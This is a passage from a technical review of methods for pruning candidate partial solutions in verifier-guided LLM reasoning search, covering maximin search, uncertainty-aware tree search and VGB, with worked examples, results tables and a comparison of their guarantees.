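With ten candidates and an 81% target, GPT-OSS-120B made a final choice on 64% to 72% of prompts, depending on the dataset, and met the target in at least 95% of random splits. With a single stage and the same kind of margin, it made a final choice on 50% to 58% of prompts and met the target in only 72% to 79% of splits.

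However, the single-stage figures for TL;DR are inconsistent. Agreement averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across the splits, so at most about one split in six could fall below 81%, but the reported failure rate is 24%. A rate that high is also surprising because the single-stage method's exact bound holds even if confidence tracks agreement badly. In that case, the procedure should stop early and accept fewer verdicts, which would reduce coverage rather than cause more failures.

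For pruning, the first stage is more useful, and its guarantee doesn't depend on these experiments. Unlike PAC-CF, though, it keeps the same number of answers whether the judge scores one far above the rest or ten almost equally. It also covers only a single cut, so the risk compounds if a pipeline makes several. A developer could avoid the compounding by recording the preferred answer's worst rank over all the rounds, as PAC-CF does with its largest gap.

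### Keeping survivors that differ

A developer without labels can still change how the search chooses which partial solutions to keep. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, show why choosing the highest score is risky. They treat a process reward model's score as the true value plus a bias and random noise. Dead ends usually outnumber viable partial solutions, so they have more chances to score high by chance.

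Suppose one viable option is worth two standard deviations of the noise more than each of 60 dead ends, and there is no bias. The viable option has a 50% chance of scoring below its true value. Each dead end has a 2.3% chance of scoring above that value, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.023)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.75

The search therefore picks a dead end at least 0.5 × 0.75 = 37% of the time. With 15 dead ends instead of 60, the same calculation gives 15%. Generating more candidates raises the chance that one is viable, but also the chance that a dead end ranks first because of noise.

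Joo and Klabjan's proof shows that the chance of having already made at least one fatal choice grows as reasoning gets deeper. It assumes that the noise stays the same or shrinks at later steps, where the answer is closer. This result differs slightly from their written claim that dead ends become more likely to get spuriously high scores with depth.

Keeping several options helps, because several dead ends must then outscore every viable option. But similar partial solutions often share the same error, so a whole group of them can get inflated scores and fill all the places. Maximin search, the method Joo and Klabjan propose, therefore penalizes similarity. From the available options it picks the group with the highest value of

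(sum of scores) − B × √(sum of similarities)

The second sum covers every ordered pair in the group, including each option paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the reward model's internal representation of the text. B sets how large a shared error the search should guard against.

For example, suppose B = 0.5 and the search can keep two options. Two nearly identical options score 0.90 and 0.88. Their similarities add up to 4, so the pair is worth 1.78 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.78. If the search instead pairs the first option with an unrelated one that scores 0.70, the similarities add up to 2 and the pair is worth 1.60 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89. Maximin search therefore keeps the unrelated pair, while ordinary beam search would keep the two near-copies.

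Joo and Klabjan prove that if similar options have similar errors and the overall size of the error is at most B, the penalty equals the largest possible error in the total score. B is unknown in practice, so they set it from how much the scores vary between the steps of a solution, which they call a heuristic.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model. The middle column selects among complete answers and prunes nothing along the way.

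| Generator and number of solutions | Ordinary beam search | Selection among complete answers | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 72.4% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.6% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.2% | 63.4% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 66.4% | 65.8% | 70.2% |

Ordinary pruning did worse than no pruning in three of the four rows, while maximin search did best in all of them. It added only about 0.3% to the running time. (The average improvement of 17% to 35% in the paper's abstract doesn't match its own results table.)

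When Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the scores on 100 problems, maximin search also lost less accuracy than beam search. At one noise level, maximin search lost 1.4% of its accuracy and beam search lost 12.7%. But Joo and Klabjan added the noise to each score independently, and the penalty is meant for errors that similar solutions share, so this test doesn't check the main argument.

Maximin search still deletes as many options as before and doesn't guarantee which ones survive. Its penalty for similarity can even hurt, because a correct solution may differ from a wrong one by a single minus sign, and the penalty makes the search less likely to keep both.

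### A second look at uncertain branches

Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, try to identify unreliable scores before the search acts on them. They have the reward model score a partial solution several times with dropout left on, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The scores tend to vary more when the solution looks unlike the model's training data. In one example, a wrong step scored 0.85 with a variance of 0.032, while a correct step scored 0.76 with a variance of 0.001.

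Their search scores each option seven times. It treats an option as uncertain if its scores vary too much, then adds a bonus to its average:

bonus = 0.3 × √(2 ln(t) / K)

where t is the number of the reasoning step and K is the number of scores so far. If the average plus the bonus comes within 0.04 of the best reliable option, the search scores the uncertain option again before deciding how many continuations to generate from it. At the tenth step, with seven scores, the bonus is 0.24. An uncertain option therefore gets a second look if its average is no more than 0.28 behind the best reliable one.

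The extra scores take fairly little time. On the hardware Song and colleagues used, generating one reasoning step took about as long as 18 passes of the reward model, so seven passes took about 40% as long as a step. They gave the competing methods the same total budget.

The experiments covered 15 combinations of generator and reward model on MATH-500, with 4 to 256 candidate solutions. The method averaged 70.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the best competing method. A small network that adjusts the search settings at each step raised this to 72.4%, but training it required problems with known answers. The uncertainty estimate seems to matter, since removing it from the version with fixed settings lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.8 points in three of the combinations.

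Song and colleagues also prove that the total loss from wrong choices grows more slowly than the number of steps, but the proof assumes that the scores are right on average and that the number of scores per option grows with depth. The travelling-salesman experiment shows why the first assumption matters, since repeated scoring barely improved the optimal step's rank there. Dropout can show that a score is unstable, but not whether it is too high or too low, and a stable score can still be wrong. The method also needs control over the reward model's network, which rules out most commercial judges.

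### Going back after a bad step

Discarding an option does less damage if the search can undo it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies a generator that writes one step at a time, using a verifier's score to make some steps more likely than others. It shows that very small errors in the score can add up.

In the simplest example, the generator writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and all strings without a c are equally good. The verifier correctly rules out c but overrates strings that end in a, say by 10%. The generator then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, which is hardly noticeable in a short string. After 1,000 letters, the expected number of a's is 1.5 standard deviations too high. After 10,000 letters, it is nearly five standard deviations too high, so the output is easy to distinguish from a fair sample.

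To see why going back helps, suppose a verifier's score is always one step late, so it reflects every step except the newest. The score doesn't help in choosing the next step, but it does show whether the previous one was good. A search can use that information only if it can erase the previous step and try again.

VGB, the method Rohatgi and colleagues propose, moves at random through the tree of partial outputs. At each point it either adds a step or erases the last one, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the verifier. They choose the probabilities so that, in the long run, finished outputs appear in the right proportions even if the scores of partial outputs are wrong, though finished outputs still need accurate scores. In tests that included generating balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB reproduced the intended distribution better than simpler sampling methods.

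Sampling outputs in the right proportions doesn't guarantee finding the best one, though. If 1% of good outputs are excellent, a perfect sampler still produces an excellent one only 1% of the time, unless the target distribution gives those outputs more weight. The walk is useful for pruning because it can undo an early mistake by returning to an earlier point and generating the missing alternative. This takes extra generation, since some steps are later erased.

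### Comparing the five rules

| Method | Labels | Extra compute | What it guarantees | What breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-CF | 60 checkable tasks per search and domain | Four scores per option, but less work overall in tests | With 95% probability, a viable option survives every comparison on the original path | Pruning changes the path; a new judge, search or domain |
| Localize-Then-Decide | Human choices, about 1,500 per dataset in the tests | Five passes of the judge with long prompts | The shortlist contains the preferred answer with a chosen probability | New kinds of prompts; repeated cuts |
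| Maximin search | None | About 0.3% more running time | A lower limit on the survivors' total value | Similar options with unrelated errors; B set too low |
| Uncertainty-aware search | None with fixed settings | At least seven reward-model passes per option | Losses grow more slowly than the number of steps | Scores that are wrong on average |
| VGB | None beyond those used to train the verifier | Generating and erasing steps | The right proportions of finished outputs in the long run | Wrong scores for finished outputs; stopping too early |

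Only the first two rules let a developer know how often a good option will survive, and both need labels that identify the good options. The other three may lose fewer good options, but a developer has to measure how many they lose.

A developer could also combine the rules by calibrating PAC-CF on the averaged scores from uncertainty-aware search. PAC-CF's guarantee holds for any score, because a poor score only makes the threshold larger. If the averaged scores rank viable options closer to the top, the threshold will shrink and the filter can delete more options at the same level of protection.
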